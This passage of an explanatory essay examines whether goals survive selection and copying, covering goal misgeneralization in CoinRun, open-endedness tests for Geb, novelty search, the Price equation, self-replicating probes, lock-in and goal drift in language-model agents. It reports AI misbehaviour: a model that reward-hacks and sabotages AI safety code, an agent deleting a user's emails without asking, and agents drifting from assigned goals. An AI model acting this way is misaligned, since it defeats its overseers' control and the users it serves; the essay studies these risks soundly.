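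Another difficulty applies to both evolution and training. A commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that a smart agent whose aim differs from the selection criterion can behave in whatever way gets it selected, if it understands the selection process. It would then pass just as an agent that wants to satisfy the criterion for its own sake would. Similarly, two networks that give the same outputs on every training example receive the same score. The commenter concludes that we cannot predict from selection pressure alone which kind of agent we will get. This does not make a hidden aim likely, since training may reach one kind of network much more easily than the other.

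#### Experiments on trained systems

Since 2019, researchers have trained systems that pursue something other than what they were rewarded for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

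The agents had always been rewarded for reaching the coin, but going to the end of the level had worked equally well in training. They mistakenly headed for the end less often when the coin had been elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels. But they may not have represented the end of the level as a goal, since a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles could produce much the same behaviour.

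MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as sabotaging code for AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The training rewarded the same cheating in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine what else the model learned. The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to discover, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

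## Whether evolution in software keeps producing new forms

Parasites, falling towers and a circuit that picked up radio signals all surprised the people who evolved them. A creator can deal with such surprises one by one, as Sims did, if the system produces only a few, but will never finish if it keeps producing new ones.

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of things without settling down. Life on Earth seems to have done this for billions of years. Whether any software has done so depends partly on the definition, and three definitions give different answers for a system called Geb. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes how Geb works.

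Geb's agents live on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, so there are never more than 400 of them. Each has a small neural network that grows according to rules in its genes. The network can make the agent turn, move forward, reproduce with the agent in front of it, or kill that agent. Its inputs come from the networks of nearby agents. Selection results only from what the agents do to one another, with no script to score them.

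In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to kill and reproduce. Its members kept one another moving, because each responded to its neighbours' signals. Some runs then produced "rebels", which used the same signals to turn towards the circling agents and attack them. Further species seemed to follow, but Channon could not work out what most of the later networks did, so he turned to statistics.

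### Measuring what lasts

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, measure evolution by how long its products last. The researcher first decides what to count, such as genes, whole genomes or families of species. The activity $a_i(t)$ of component $i$ is the number of time steps for which it has existed so far, and it falls to zero if the component dies out. The total is

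$$A(t) = \sum_i a_i(t) = D(t) \times \bar{A}(t)$$

where $D$ is the number of components present and $\bar{A}$ their average activity. A second statistic, new activity, covers only components that have recently lasted long enough to count as useful. Evolution is unbounded if total activity keeps growing and new activity stays above zero. Total activity alone is not enough, because ten genomes that never changed would add ten units at every step.

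Some components last by luck. To allow for this, the researchers run a "shadow" population alongside the real one. Whenever an individual is born or dies in the real population, the same happens in the shadow, but to an individual picked at random. Only activity beyond the level in the shadow population counts as a sign of adaptation.

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, a model in which agents fight, trade and mate. Echo showed no adaptive activity at some settings and bounded activity at others. The fossil record passed because the number of families kept growing, but the test was easier for it than for software. Fossils have no shadow population, so the researchers assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the growth.

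*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) reports that two other artificial systems, Evita and Bugs, did not show the biosphere's rising trends when tested in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997). Researchers also tested systems similar to Tierra, and none passed.

#### Geb's result

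In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon reported that Geb was the first artificial system to pass the test without continuing human involvement. He also pointed out two weaknesses in the test.

After millions of random births and deaths, the shadow population no longer resembles the real one, so it is a poor guide to what chance would do there. A single survivor can also distort the average activity. Suppose a system has ten components, of which one lasts forever and the other nine are replaced every 100 steps. After a million steps, the average activity is about 100,000, although a typical component never gets beyond 100.

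Channon's revised test resets the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. A component gains a point if it survives in the real population but not in the shadow, and loses one if the reverse happens. The test also requires the median activity to grow, which a single survivor cannot achieve. Geb passed again in most of 20 runs. In three others the population effectively died out, and in two the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blames the small world, which has room for only one or two species at a time.

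Geb passes the test differently from the fossil record. In the fossil record, the number of families grows while their average activity stays bounded, whereas in Geb the number of components is bounded and their average activity grows. Useful genes accumulate ever longer histories and new useful ones keep appearing, but this does not guarantee new behaviour, because different genes can have the same effect. Channon grouped similar genes to reduce this problem but could not remove it.

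#### Doubts about the test

Channon reports that Stout and Spector designed deliberately unlifelike systems to pass the revised test, and that all of them failed. This is some evidence that passing the test is not trivial.

De Pinho and Sinapayen applied the revised test to the Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents evolve to detect and eat one another. They counted each value of an inherited trait, such as a speed of 3, as a component. Before they subtracted the shadow's activity, total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs and levelled off in 4, while the trend was unclear in the other 8. After the subtraction, no run passed the test. The system might do better if they counted species instead of trait values, so the result depends on what the researcher chooses to count. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher who has to choose in advance may also miss a new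 kind of component.

De Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye from runs of two million steps, and no finite run can show that growth will continue forever. Bedau and colleagues' formal definition of "unbounded" is also stricter than the ordinary meaning, because it requires growth in proportion to time. A total that grew with the logarithm of time would count as bounded, even though it never stopped growing.

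### Conditions and observers

Another approach is to ask whether a system has the features that open-ended evolution needs. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four in 2014, which Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. Geb seems to have three of them:

| Condition | Does Geb meet it? |
|---|---|
| Individuals must meet a minimal standard before they can reproduce | Yes. An agent has to attempt reproduction with another agent in front of it |
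| Evolution creates new ways of meeting that standard | Yes, at least early on. The circling agents gave the rebels signals to follow and partners to reproduce with |
| Individuals decide how to interact with the world | Yes, through their networks |
| The way individuals are encoded does not limit their complexity | No. Genomes can grow, but a network can have at most 20 nodes |

Channon set the limit on nodes to save memory, and a larger computer would allow a higher one. But every computer has some limit, so a strict reading of the fourth condition would exclude all software. The conditions are also meant to be necessary, not sufficient, so a system could meet all four and still stop producing anything new.

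Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. The observer sees a system's products one after another. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the error in predicting product $T$ after seeing the first $t$ products. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every $T > t$, there is a later product $T'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

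An observer who stops learning at time $t$ will thus always encounter something harder to predict. The system is learnable if, whenever $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so seeing more products always helps. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. A television that shows random noise fails, because nothing new remains to be learned once the observer knows that the picture is random. Switching between unrelated channels keeps surprising the observer, but earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

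Nobody has measured these errors for Geb. Channon could not in practice understand Geb's later behaviours, or even recognise which were new. Geb may therefore not be learnable for a person watching the screen, though it might be for a statistical model trained on millions of the agents' movements.

The definition also allows each increase in prediction error to be smaller than the last. If the error rose from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4 and so on, every product would be harder to predict than the one before, but the error would never exceed 1. An observer might reasonably think that such a system had stopped producing anything new.

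### Why artificial worlds level off

Hughes and colleagues also accept that a system can be open-ended for only a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The world has 25 billion possible tasks, but the agent starts to gain fewer new abilities after about a month of training, because the tasks are not varied enough and its network is too small. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that have to cross them, would stop producing anything new once the agents could handle every course it can generate.

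Tierra has a similar limit. Its environment provides only memory and processor time, so new opportunities have to come from other programs, which mainly provide code for copying. Extra code also takes time to copy, so it has to bring a benefit quickly. Once short replicators, parasites and defences have evolved, few larger changes are likely to bring enough benefit to make up for the added copying time. This is a plausible explanation for why evolution levels off in Tierra-like worlds, but it needs to be tested with experiments that vary what the environment provides.

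Ashford and colleagues report that Barricelli's number worlds produced organisms but not open-ended evolution when the same rule applied everywhere. Worlds with different rules in different patches stayed active for longer.

A changing environment may not be enough either. In the experiments that Channon cites, Stout and Spector found that simple selection criteria tend to favour either new components or lasting ones. Getting both requires conditions that keep changing in ways that demand new features while old ones stay useful. In Stringmol, defences against parasites disappeared once parasites became rare, so the population kept changing without accumulating much.

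### Rewarding difference instead of progress

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, removes the goal from the selection criterion altogether. In a maze, where the goal is to reach the exit, it works like this:

1. Let each simulated robot move for a fixed time, and record where it ends up.
2. Compare this position with those of the other robots and with an archive of earlier positions. A robot's novelty is its average distance from the $k$ nearest ones.
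3. Add the positions of the most novel robots to the archive.
4. Copy the most novel robots with random changes to their networks, and start again.

In symbols, the novelty of a robot that ends at $x$ is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the nearest recorded positions. The exit doesn't appear in this formula. The experimenter uses it only to decide when to stop.

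Suppose only a wall separates a dead end from the exit. Scoring robots by their closeness to the exit favours those that enter the dead end and penalises any that turn back to look for another route. Under novelty search, the dead end soon becomes crowded. If $k = 2$ and the nearest recorded positions are each one unit away, another robot that stops there scores only 1. A robot that stops in an unexplored corridor, with its nearest neighbours 6 and 8 units away, scores 7, even if it is further from the exit.

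Lehman and Stanley compared the two methods in a maze with misleading dead ends. Robots selected for ending up somewhere new reached the exit far more often than robots selected for getting close to it.

The experimenter still decides what counts as different. Comparing robots by their final positions works well in a maze because the walls limit where they can go, so a search that keeps reaching new places will probably find the exit. In an open field, robots could keep scoring well by going further away.

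Dropping the goal also gives the creator less control over what appears. A search that rewards closeness to the exit at least favours robots that do roughly what the creator wants. Novelty search scores a robot that finds the exit no higher than one that reaches an equally unfamiliar corner. This hardly matters in a simulated maze, where the experimenter can keep one robot and delete the rest. It would matter more if the search could produce something harmful before anyone could inspect it.

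### Language models as judges of novelty

Distances are easy to measure in a maze, but it is harder to measure how much two programs or stories differ in ways people care about. Two files of random characters may differ more than two good novels. Hughes and colleagues see this difficulty as the field's main historical problem. They suggest using foundation models, which are large AI models, such as language models, trained on broad collections of data. Because they are trained on a good deal of human writing, these models can generate sensible variations and predict which ones people would find interesting.

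By 2024, researchers had tried both. In one line of work that Hughes and colleagues describe, an evolutionary algorithm used language models to write variations of a text and assess their quality and diversity. In another, a language model selected interesting tasks for an agent to learn. FunSearch used a model to evolve programs that produced new results in mathematics.

The same paper argues that a foundation model trained once on fixed data is not open-ended by itself, because an observer who had fully learned the data would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. Retraining the model on new data, or combining it with an outside check on its output, could avoid this.

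The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) and Digital Red Queen (2026) used models mainly to propose changes and tests to select among those changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive preserved some variety, but the system's rising score does not show that new kinds of agent would keep appearing. In Digital Red Queen, the warriors' fighting records converged while their code stayed varied, so measuring novelty by comparing code would not have revealed the convergence.

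A model used to rate novelty would also become part of the selection criterion. Candidates that the model wrongly rated as interesting could then spread, as the sorting program that returned an empty list did. The model might also reject a valuable candidate because nothing in the training data resembled it.

### Creativity and control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that creativity and control are in tension in any open-ended search. They distinguish the experimenter's intended goal, the criterion the algorithm uses for selection, and the goals that the resulting agents evolve. The selection criterion in an ordinary search is usually a direct translation of the intended goal, but in an open-ended search it is a guess about what conditions might eventually produce the desired result. They compare the experimenter to someone regulating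 an economy or allocating research funds.

Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that both want a particular technology. One lets scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, so it makes many discoveries, including weapons. The other tells scientists what to work on and restricts what they share, which is safer but probably slows progress. They leave open whether better institutions could avoid this tradeoff.

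Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) go further in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, arguing that open-ended AI "trades control for creativity" and that unpredictability follows from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. At any time, an observer of a novel system will be unable to predict some of its later products well. We may therefore learn little from a safety check today about what the system will produce next year.

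The definition implies that some products will be hard to predict, but not that they will be harmful. Ray did not restrict what Tierra's programs could become, and nobody foresaw the parasites, but he confined the programs to a simulated computer. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply that a system will become misaligned with human values.

One of their recent examples is also weak evidence for the link. An AI agent called OpenClaw deleted a user's emails after its software shortened its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. This was a serious loss of control, but the agent was still working on its original task and had not invented anything.

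Results from the soup of Cicala and colleagues suggest that more control does not always reduce creativity. Populations in linked niches solved harder tasks there than populations with a single task did. The researchers chose all 32 tasks and checked the answers, so they benefited from variety without giving up their goal.

In the same experiments, tighter control over copying seems to have improved the results but reduced the variety of ways programs reached them. Having the system do the copying raised success on the hard tasks, but solutions to any one task then usually descended from programs that had solved the same easier task. When programs had to copy themselves, the ancestry of the solutions varied more between runs, at every mutation rate the researchers tried. Their tracking shows only which solved task a lineage had most recently received material from, so it may not identify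 where the useful code began.

A creator could also reward novelty but discard anything that breaks a rule, such as robots that hit a wall. How much this hinders evolution depends on what the discarded candidates would have led to. In Avida, for example, a rule against losing functions would have blocked a harmful mutation that led to EQU. Other rules might exclude only candidates with no useful descendants, but the creator rarely knows this in advance.

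A rule of this kind also comes too late if testing the candidate is dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose experiments in which a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without trying a forbidden one. They also suggest stopping an open-ended search partway, continuing it several times from the same point with different random choices, and measuring how far the results diverge. If the results are usually similar, the creator can predict something about the outcome, even if not the details.

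Control may also be easier once the search has produced something. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people bred friendly dogs from wolves and tamed foxes in only 30 generations. On the other hand, the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders chose which animals reproduced in every generation, whereas nobody chose which toads did.

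## How a goal changes or holds as it is copied

A population of self-copying programs keeps its creator's goal only if programs with that goal leave about as many copies as the rest and the copies inherit the goal. Similarly, if the fox breeders had stopped choosing tame parents, the foxes would have stayed tame only if tame foxes had about as many cubs as the rest and passed on their tameness.

### The Price equation

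In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two. Let $z_i$ measure how far program $i$ keeps the original goal, from 1 if it keeps all of it to 0 if it keeps none. Let $w_i$ be the number of copies the program leaves in the next generation, counting itself if it survives. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the average difference in $z$ between those copies and the program they came from. A bar marks an average over the population. The average in the next generation is

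$$\bar z' = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(z_i + \Delta z_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and subtracting the old average $\bar z$ gives the Price equation:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

The covariance term measures selection for or against the goal. It is positive if programs that keep more of the goal leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the goal is unrelated to reproduction. The other term measures how the goal changes during copying, giving more weight to parents that leave more copies.

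Suppose two of four programs have the goal. Those two make two copies each and the others make three, so $\bar w$ is 2.5. One of the four copies made by the programs with the goal loses it through an error. The covariance is −0.25, so the selection term is −0.1, and the copying term is also −0.1. The share of programs with the goal therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which matches a direct count of three among the ten new programs.

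The equation holds for any population because it only tallies changes in the population, so it can't predict which programs will leave more copies. An average of 0.5 may mean that half the programs keep the whole goal or that all of them keep half of it, and a creator might care a great deal about the difference.

### A goal that makes no difference to reproduction

Suppose a program stores its goal in 100 sites, such as bytes, that have no effect on how well it reproduces. Copying alters each site once in a million times. The selection term is zero, so errors are the only source of change. The chance that a lineage still has all 100 sites intact after 10,000 generations is

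$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100 \times 10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

After some 6,900 generations, half of the lineages have an altered site in the goal. About 37 per cent still have the goal exactly as it was after about 10,000 generations, and fewer than 1 per cent do after 50,000.

The damage depends on how the goal is encoded. An average lineage has 99 of its 100 sites intact after 10,000 generations. If one wrong byte makes the goal meaningless, most lineages have lost it, but if each byte contributes a little, the goal has hardly changed. The 37 per cent is also an average over many populations. Programs in the same population inherit errors from shared ancestors, so a particular population may be almost entirely intact or almost entirely altered.

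Errors need not be random, either. Farmer and Belin, whom Lo and Zhao cite, expected as early as 1991 that artificial organisms would pass on acquired characteristics directly and would change by design. If inherited learning removes 1 per cent of what remains of the goal in each generation, the average $z$ halves in 69 generations, about a hundredth of the time that random errors take to alter half the lineages in the example above. (An AI agent's goal may shift within a single run as well, without any copying.)

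### A faster variant without the goal

Now let copying be perfect, but suppose that one program in a million lacks the goal and reproduces 1 per cent faster than the others. The ratio of goal-free programs to the rest grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation, so the variant reaches half the population after

$$\frac{\ln 10^6}{\ln 1.01} \approx 1{,}390$$

generations.

The variant makes up less than 1 per cent of the population until about generation 925, then grows from 1 to 50 per cent over the next 460 generations. In the Price equation, the selection term lowers the average by only a hundred-millionth per generation at the start, but by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation when the two kinds are equally common. The takeover would last some 13,800 generations with an advantage of 0.1 per cent and 145 with an advantage of 10 per cent.

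The calculation assumes a population large enough for chance not to matter. If the one in a million is a single program, its line will probably die out, because even a slightly better program often dies before it copies itself. Under the usual assumptions about random variation in offspring, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage establishes itself only about 2 per cent of the time. But these low odds do little to protect the goal if the variant keeps arising. With the error rate of the previous example, a million programs produce about 100 altered copies in every generation. If losing the goal always brought a 1 per cent advantage, about two of these copies would establish themselves per generation.

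### How much copying error selection can correct

Selection can also work for the goal, as the reward for EQU did in Avida. Suppose that programs with the goal intact leave $\sigma$ copies for every one that the other programs leave, and that a fraction $Q$ of their copies come out intact. If the share of intact programs is $x$, the share in the next generation is

$$x' = \frac{\sigma Q x}{\sigma x + 1 - x}$$

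This settles at

$$x^* = \frac{\sigma Q - 1}{\sigma - 1}$$

which is above zero only if $\sigma Q > 1$. The extra copies have to make up for the spoiled ones. If the goal takes up $L$ sites and copying alters each with probability $u$, then $Q = (1-u)^L \approx e^{-uL}$, and the condition becomes

$$L < \frac{\ln \sigma}{u}$$

The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, the error threshold, in 1971. He wanted to know how long the first self-copying molecules could have been before errors destroyed the information in them.

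In the example with 100 sites, selection can preserve the goal if the goal brings an advantage of more than about 0.01 per cent. With an advantage of 1 per cent, about 99 per cent of programs keep the goal for as long as the advantage lasts. The same advantage could preserve a goal of up to about 9,950 sites, and a twofold advantage could preserve one of up to about 693,000. A 32-fold advantage, like the reward for EQU, would preserve a function even if 96 per cent of copies lost it.

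None of this helps preserve a goal that brings no advantage. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, any error rate above zero eventually eliminates the goal. If $\sigma$ is below 1, an established goal-free lineage will take over however accurately organisms with the goal copy themselves.

Crossing the error threshold doesn't mean that the population dies out. It loses one sequence but may go on reproducing well with others. Eigen's argument is about sequences, but a goal can usually be written as many different sequences. The simple formula counts every altered sequence as a failure, so it exaggerates how easily errors destroy such a goal.

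#### Survival of the flattest

The program that copies itself fastest may lose to a slower one whose offspring are less vulnerable to mutation. Suppose a fast program reproduces at 1.5 times the rate of a slow one, but 90 per cent of mutations ruin a copy of the fast program and only 40 per cent ruin a copy of the slow one. With an average of $U$ mutations per copy, their effective rates of reproduction are $1.5\,e^{-0.9U}$ and $e^{-0.4U}$. At an average of one mutation in every ten copies, the fast program's rate is 1.37 and the slow program's is 0.96. At two mutations per copy, the rates are 0.25 and 0.45. The slow program has the advantage above about 0.8 mutations per copy.

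In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues, including Lenski, Ofria and Adami, evolved 40 pairs of populations in Avida. Each pair came from a different ancestor, and one population in each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population ended up replicating more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-mutation population. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough.

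They called the result "survival of the flattest". On a map where height stands for how fast a program reproduces, the fast programs sat on steep peaks, where nearly every mutation led down. The slow ones sat on lower, flatter ground, where a mutation often made little difference.

High mutation rates favour programs that reproduce well despite mutations, but the goals of those programs may not survive. A program can be robust because much of its code, including the code for its goal, has no effect on how well it copies itself. Mutations can then destroy the goal without slowing the lineage's reproduction. A creator who wants the goal to last would prefer a program that stops copying itself when its goal is damaged.

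### Checking copies against a reference

Software has a defence against copying errors that most of biology lacks. A computer can compare a copy with the original, byte by byte, and discard the copy if they differ. It can also keep several copies and compare them with one another.

Suppose the program in the first example carries three copies of each of its 100 sites. In every generation it compares the three copies, keeps the majority version, and writes three new copies. A site now goes wrong only if errors hit at least two of its three copies in the same generation, which happens about three times in a trillion. The chance that the goal survives 10,000 generations intact rises from 37 to 99.9997 per cent.

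More efficient codes spread the information over many pieces so that some can be lost. A commenter on the LessWrong post *nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* says that a message stored at twice its original length survives the loss of half its pieces. This is right if the decoder knows which pieces are missing. If pieces have changed undetected, a code of that length is guaranteed to repair the message only when the changes affect no more than about a quarter of all the pieces. Either way, as the commenter says, adding more redundancy takes few extra resources, and self-replicating robots "don't need to evolve randomly".

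In the Price equation, repairing errors shrinks the copying term almost to nothing. Discarding faulty copies acts on the selection term, because a deleted program leaves no descendants. A small amount of deletion can hold back a faster variant. If a script inspects programs at random in every generation and deletes any that lack the goal, a variant without the goal that has a 1 per cent advantage declines once the script inspects more than about 1 per cent of the population. But the script must be able to detect and delete the variant, and variants that evade inspection or removal would have an advantage of their own.

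### Self-reproducing space probes

The longest argument about whether copied machines would keep their purpose is about self-replicating space probes, which nobody has built. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilisation would explore the galaxy with probes that build copies of themselves from local material. Since no such probe has turned up in the solar system, he concluded that there are no other advanced civilisations. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) recounts the debate that followed.

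This conclusion would not follow if there were a reason why nobody would launch such a probe, and readers of *Physics Today* suggested several in letters in 1982. According to a digest in Science Frontiers, one was that space radiation might alter the machines' programs and so change their behaviour and objectives, and that the machines might even turn on their makers as competitors. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued soon afterwards that a prudent civilisation would not build self-reproducing probes, because it could not be sure of controlling their multiplication.

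#### Kowald's error catastrophe

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) proposes that builders would launch such probes but they would wear out. In 1963, the biologist Leslie Orgel suggested that living cells face a similar danger. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, themselves contain proteins. If they make mistakes, they produce slightly worse ribosomes, which make more mistakes.

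This does not have to end in collapse. Suppose that each generation of machines makes fresh errors at a rate $a$ and also passes on a multiple $b$ of the errors in the machines that built it:

$$e_{n+1} = a + b\,e_n$$

If $b$ is less than 1, errors settle at $a/(1-b)$. With $a$ at 1 per cent and $b$ at 0.5, they never rise above 2 per cent. If $b$ is 1 or more, they grow until nothing works, which is called error catastrophe. Kowald notes that $b$ is normally below 1 in cells.

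Kowald's model assumes that probes copy themselves imperfectly. Each generation has 95 per cent of the function of the one before, and replication slows as function declines and stops at 10 per cent. With stars five light years apart and probes that fly at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. The expansion halts after 45 generations, about 225 light years from its starting point. Probes that copied themselves perfectly would cover that distance in 45,000 years.

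He accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids this fate, but thinks they would have no reason to. Inspection takes time and needs machines that the probe must also build. Even in a civilisation that had abolished ageing, individuals would live for only a few thousand years, and they would prefer a probe that reaches the nearest stars quickly to one that can go on for ever. This is a weak explanation for an empty solar system, since a single more patient civilisation would refute it. The model also leaves out selection. All its probes decline at the same rate, whereas in a real population those that happened to build more accurate copies would travel further and leave more descendants.

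Kowald's catastrophe also leaves the goal intact. He stresses that the errors build up in the hardware without changing a single bit in the probe's computers, so a probe near the end of the expansion he describes would have perfect instructions but be unable to follow them. He expects the probes never to question their mission.

Builders might respond by letting probes copy themselves as sloppily as living things do and relying on selection to keep them going. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) concludes that builders who accepted vast error and mostly failed offspring would no longer be doing engineering. They would have seeded a biosphere and "lost the ability to say what it will become".

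#### Fewer generations

Kowald's probes hop from star to star, so the number of generations grows with distance. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, had already described an expansion that reaches nearly every star in two or three generations. They propose launching probes from the solar system at every galaxy within reach, which would be 4.1 billion galaxies if the probes travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light. They allow 40 probes for each galaxy, to be sure that one arrives, and each carries a self-copying machine of about 30 grams. On arrival, the machine builds a launcher and sends probes to all the stars around it.

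The economist Robin Hanson had argued that colonists who move in short hops would evolve to grab resources and move on as fast as possible. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that with few generations, there is much less opportunity for such a change, and a civilisation could keep its motives uniform across all its colonies.

Fewer generations do reduce the share of altered probes. If one copying in 10,000 spoils the goal, as in the example with 100 sites, three generations spoil it in only 0.03 per cent of lineages. But of the 4.1 billion probes that reach a galaxy, about 410,000 would arrive with an altered goal after the first copying alone, and some of these might multiply without restraint. Storing the goal in triplicate would reduce the expected number to about one. The number of generations also doesn't account for damage during the journey, which can last billions of years. Armstrong and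 Sandberg assume that a probe's contents can stay inert for that long and that the probe can repair minor damage, so their low number of generations does not by itself resolve the concern about radiation.

In an online discussion of such probes, Remmelt quotes a passage arguing that comparing redundant copies and using error-correcting codes make substantive mutation many orders of magnitude less likely than in life on Earth. The AI researcher Carl Shulman comments that this overstates what the codes contribute. He thinks they matter because they let the same programs remain available for aeons and evaluate later changes. Remmelt sees a contradiction in relying on this for a probe that must also be adaptable enough to learn.

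### Holding a goal for millions of years

Shulman had developed the idea with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), a report on what would follow if AI systems could do everything that people can do. The three argue that it would then be possible to store complex goals digitally without losing any information, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions change when their members die, forget, or come to want something else, but an institution staffed by AI systems could store its founding members and restore them when needed. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent opponents would be likely to end it.

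The storage part of this argument is strong. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show how few copies it takes. If each copy has a probability $\mu$ of disappearing in any period, and someone replaces lost copies in time, the chance of never losing all of them is

$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \mu^{N(t)}\right)$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of copies in period $t$. With any fixed number, $P$ is zero, because the unlucky period in which every copy disappears will come sooner or later. But the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time. Suppose that $\mu$ is 1 per cent and that $N(t)$ is $1 + \log_{10} t$, rounded up to a whole number. There are then seven copies after a million periods, and the chance that at least one survives for ever is over 98 per cent.

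The result depends on the copies failing independently. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice, such as a disaster that destroys every copy or a fault in the system that looks for missing ones. That system also needs backups, and something has to replace those backups when they fail. The calculation covers only missing copies. A copy with an altered goal may be more dangerous, because the system might use it to replace the others.

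Besides storage, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's claim about millions of years requires most of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The institution has to prevent rivals without its goal from outgrowing it, or the selection term in the Price equation will become negative for that goal. Accurate copying can't prevent this, since the faster variant in the second example took over even though every program copied itself perfectly.

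### The same code in new circumstances

The networks that ran past the coin in CoinRun did so when only the coin's position had changed. Their weights were still exactly what training had produced, so a byte-by-byte comparison would have found no errors.

A written goal can fail in the same way. Suppose the engineer with the full disk adds the instruction she had left out, telling her programs to free space without losing anybody's work. Ten years later, the company's disk holds every past version of every document, along with AI-written drafts that no person has read. The instruction has survived in every copy, but she never decided whether an old version counts as somebody's work. Programs that delete old versions and programs that keep them could both be said to match the original perfectly.

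The $z$ in the Price equation therefore needs a specific definition. If it measures the fraction of the original text or code that a program retains, error correction can hold it at 1 almost indefinitely. If it measures how closely the program's behavior matches what its creator would have wanted, it can fall while the code stays the same.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a whole mind along with its written instructions. An institution could then restart the mind in its original state and ask it how to judge a new case. This is better than relying on a written rule, and it avoids some of the drift that comes from learning, because the restored mind has learned nothing since it was stored. But a mind from the distant past has to be told about the present before it can judge, and whoever briefs it decides what to tell it. Learning enough to understand the question also makes it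 slightly different from the mind the founders stored. And restoring the mind restores any mistake in its original goal, along with any tendency of its network to behave unexpectedly in a world unlike its training.

### Who enforces the check

A program can carry its own checking code, but copying can damage that code too. A copy that has lost it no longer rejects faulty offspring and saves the time that checking takes. Stringmol's replicators lost their defences against parasites in this way once parasites had become rare. A built-in check can make the first failure extremely unlikely, which is enough for many purposes, but after a failure nothing in the program itself restores the check.

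Someone outside the lineage can do better, as long as that person controls whether the programs reproduce. Avida's experimenters had this control because their organisms could run only in Avida. A company that releases new versions of a program only from its own master copy has similar control, since errors on customers' machines never get back to the master. But if the customers' copies can copy themselves, the company would have to find them and have both the right and the means to delete them.

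The delay alone would prevent anyone at home from policing a probe a hundred light years away. A report of a faulty copy would take a century to reach home, and an order to destroy it would take another century to return. The probes would have to police one another, using reference copies that have been through the same journeys.

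## Goal drift measured in language-model agents

A language-model agent with tools such as a web browser or a trading account usually gets its goal from a few sentences in its system prompt. These instructions come at the start of the context, the text the model reads before each step. The context grows as the agent works because the code around the model adds every message, action and result to it. The agent can begin to pursue a different goal even while the original one remains in the context unchanged.

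### Drift by action and by omission

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, they instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced it to choose between the two. The agent then received emails from investors and news articles in favour of the other goal, but no explicit instruction to change.

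All four models, which date from 2024, drifted under this pressure. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible) by comparing how much of its budget an agent put into the right stocks with and without the pressure. Agents told simply to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told simply to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the researchers added to the prompt that the assigned goal was the agent's only one.

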